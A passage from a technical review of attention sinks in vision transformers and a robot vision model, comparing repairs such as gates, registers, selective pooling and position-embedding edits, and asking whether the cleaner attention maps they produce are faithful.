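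Adding the pathway wasn't enough to make the model use it. In the toy broadcast task described earlier, the sink in the second layer still received 91% of the attention. The team therefore added a penalty on the part of the attention update that all tokens have in common:

$$P = \frac{n\,\|\bar o\|^2}{\sum_i \|o_i\|^2},$$

where $\bar o$ is the average update over $n$ tokens. $P$ is 1 if every token gets the same update and 0 if the updates average to zero. With the penalty, the largest share of attention on any token fell to 6%, and the task error was about the same as before. Replacing $g$ with its value from another input changed the output in nearly the right direction for that input, so the shared content had moved to the new pathway.

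The team then trained four large ViTs. They counted a sink when at least 90% of the tokens in a head each directed at least half their attention to the same token. The fourth column below is the total number of sinks minus those on the CLS token. The total also includes sinks that fit neither type.

| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | Sinks on patches per image | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation scores |
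|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 60.2% | 21.2 and 60.1 |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 1.86 | 61.0% | 21.6 and 59.5 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 54.9% | 18.1 and 52.7 |
| Gates, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 60.6% | 21.7 and 61.0 |

Gates eliminated the no-op sinks but increased the broadcast sinks about 40-fold. Fesser and colleagues conclude that changing how a model suppresses updates can also change how it shares information. The increase is a stronger finding than the elimination because it held under every stricter counting rule they tried, while under those rules the standard model had very few no-op sinks to eliminate. But the count uses the value vector before the gate acts, so some of these broadcast sinks may pass on less than they seem to.

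For importance maps, the number of sinks on patches matters most, and gates increased it from 0.11 to 1.86 per image. A gated ViT could therefore have more false bright spots than an ordinary one. The result may not carry over to language models. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from which Fesser and colleagues took their gates, describes gated language models as free of attention sinks.

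Together, the global pathway and the penalty removed the patch sinks but lowered ImageNet accuracy by more than five points. Adding gates restored the accuracy and gave the best segmentation scores, but the resulting model had about five times as many patch sinks as the standard one. Each row is a single training run, and the two models with the pathway also started with their layers' outputs scaled differently, so small differences are hard to interpret.

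### Choosing which patches form the CLS vector

Shi and colleagues change how the model collects its final answer. They no longer let the CLS token gather information through attention, and instead build the CLS vector from selected patches after the last layer. For each coordinate $j$ of the vector, they choose the $K$ patches with the highest "stability" and average their values:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\hat x_{ij}}{|\hat x_{ij}-x_{ij}|+\varepsilon}, \qquad x_{\mathrm{CLS},j} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in I_K(j)} x_{ij}.$$

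Here $x_{ij}$ is coordinate $j$ of patch $i$, and $I_K(j)$ is the set of chosen patches. To get $\hat x_{ij}$, they treat the patch's coordinates, in order, as a signal and smooth it with a Fourier transform. They expect this smoothing to change patches on the object less than background patches.

Pretraining with this method moved the top patch onto the object much more often, and the high-norm tokens disappeared as well.

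| Training method | Top patch on object, standard ViT | With selective pooling | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 42.7% | 55.1% | 68.4% |
| Images only (DINO) | 44.5% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Images with captions (CLIP) | 39.8% | 50.1% | 53.9% |

The explanation based on smoothing is hard to accept as it stands, because the order of coordinates in an ordinary transformer is arbitrary. Renumbering them, and the weights to match, would change the smoothed signal but not the model's output. Training with the new pooling might give the order a meaning, but nothing guarantees that smoothness marks the object.

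The formula also favours positive values. If smoothing changes 2.1 to 2.0, the score is about 20, but if it changes −2.1 to −2.0, the score is about −20. The method therefore resembles max pooling, which takes the highest value of each coordinate. In a comparison of CLIP-style models, max pooling did achieve most of the improvement in segmentation:

| How the model forms the CLS vector | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
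|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8% | 10.7 |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3% | 13.5 |
| Max pooling | 53.1% | 71.9 |
| Selective pooling, 98 patches per coordinate | 56.2% | 75.9 |

Selecting patches separately for each coordinate seems to matter more than the smoothing. The full method still did better than max pooling on both measures, and it was no less accurate than attention.

In this model's last step, we can see exactly which patches supplied each coordinate of the CLS vector. But the patch vectors still contain information from other patches, so a chosen patch on the object doesn't prove that the evidence came from its pixels. The similarity score is also less independent than before, because it compares patches with a vector made from those same patches. Masking the pixels of the highest-scoring patches, as Shi and colleagues did with the ordinary ViT, would show whether the new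 map identifies evidence or only looks more sensible.

### Repairing the fixed cells in a robot's vision

The fixed bright cells in the SigLIP encoder used by Larchenko and colleagues needed a different repair, because they seemed to come from the position embeddings. While continuing to train an existing robot model, the team added eight registers for each camera, eight more empty tokens to the language model, and four to the part that produces movements. It also gave every attention layer in the language model and the movement part a learned sink with its own key and value, much like the constant that Jiang and colleagues used.

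The new registers didn't take over the role of the bright cells on their own. Early in the main training run, the bright cells were unchanged and the registers had barely moved from their starting values. This is plausibly because the model already had working sinks, so there was little pressure in training to replace them. Sinks also stayed in place when other developers retrained DINOv2 for depth estimation.

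The team then edited the model partway through training. They copied the position embeddings of the brightest cells into the registers and replaced each of those cells' embeddings with the average of its neighbours' embeddings. They also reset the optimiser's stored averages for the edited parameters, because the old averages would have kept pushing those parameters in the old direction. The training loss rose briefly and recovered within a few hundred steps, and the attention maps became readable.

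The quick recovery suggests that the sinks' computation either moved to the new tokens or was unnecessary, but the published results don't show which. The team says it has no evidence that the changes made the robot more successful.

The published pictures probably exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The "before" and "after" maps show different tasks and use different colour scales. In the "after" map, every cell with more than four times the average attention has the same colour, so a very strong sink would look no brighter than a moderately important patch.

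### Is a cleaner map more faithful?

A map can become cleaner either because the model no longer uses a misleading token or because the map no longer shows it. Suppose the sink in the earlier four-patch example becomes a register that still contributes 4.00 to the class score, while the object contributes 0.50 and the two background patches 0.05 each. A map of the patches leaves out the register, so the object accounts for 0.50 of the visible 0.60, or 83%.

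That map is roughly right if the register copied its content from the object. If the register copied a background patch instead, the object supplies only 0.50 of the full 4.60, or 11%, but the map looks the same. With a register, the map can therefore miss the model's reliance on the background. The global pathway has the same problem, because a map of attention weights doesn't show anything that travels through it. A faithful map has to trace whatever comes from the register or pathway back to the pixels.

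The usual tests, including the overlap scores from Jiang and colleagues and the top-patch score from Shi and colleagues, can't detect this because they mostly check whether the map resembles the object. Maps that look clean can still score poorly on these tests. In the table for DINOv2-L, the model with trained registers had clean-looking maps but the lowest overlap with the object. It labeled more pixels correctly overall (91.4% compared with 87.6%), which could happen if its maps covered less of both the background and the object.

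None of the comparisons above masks the pixels that the repaired map highlights to check whether the answer changes. They therefore don't directly test whether the map is faithful after repair with registers, test-time registers, gates, the global pathway, selective pooling or the position-embedding edit. The interventions by Jiang and colleagues come closest, but they test what the high-norm tokens do, not whether the answer depends on the remaining bright patches.

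Work on vision-language models has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier methods treat attention on visual sinks as misplaced and redistribute it across the rest of the image. When Zhang and colleagues removed the sinks instead, the object ranked higher on the map but received no more attention.

Test-time registers are best suited to a direct test, because the model keeps its weights and nearly all its accuracy. Researchers could choose images for which the model gives the same answer with and without the registers, then mask the highest-ranked patches from each map, using the same realistic fills. If the cleaned map is more faithful, masking its top patches should change the answer more often than masking those of the original map.
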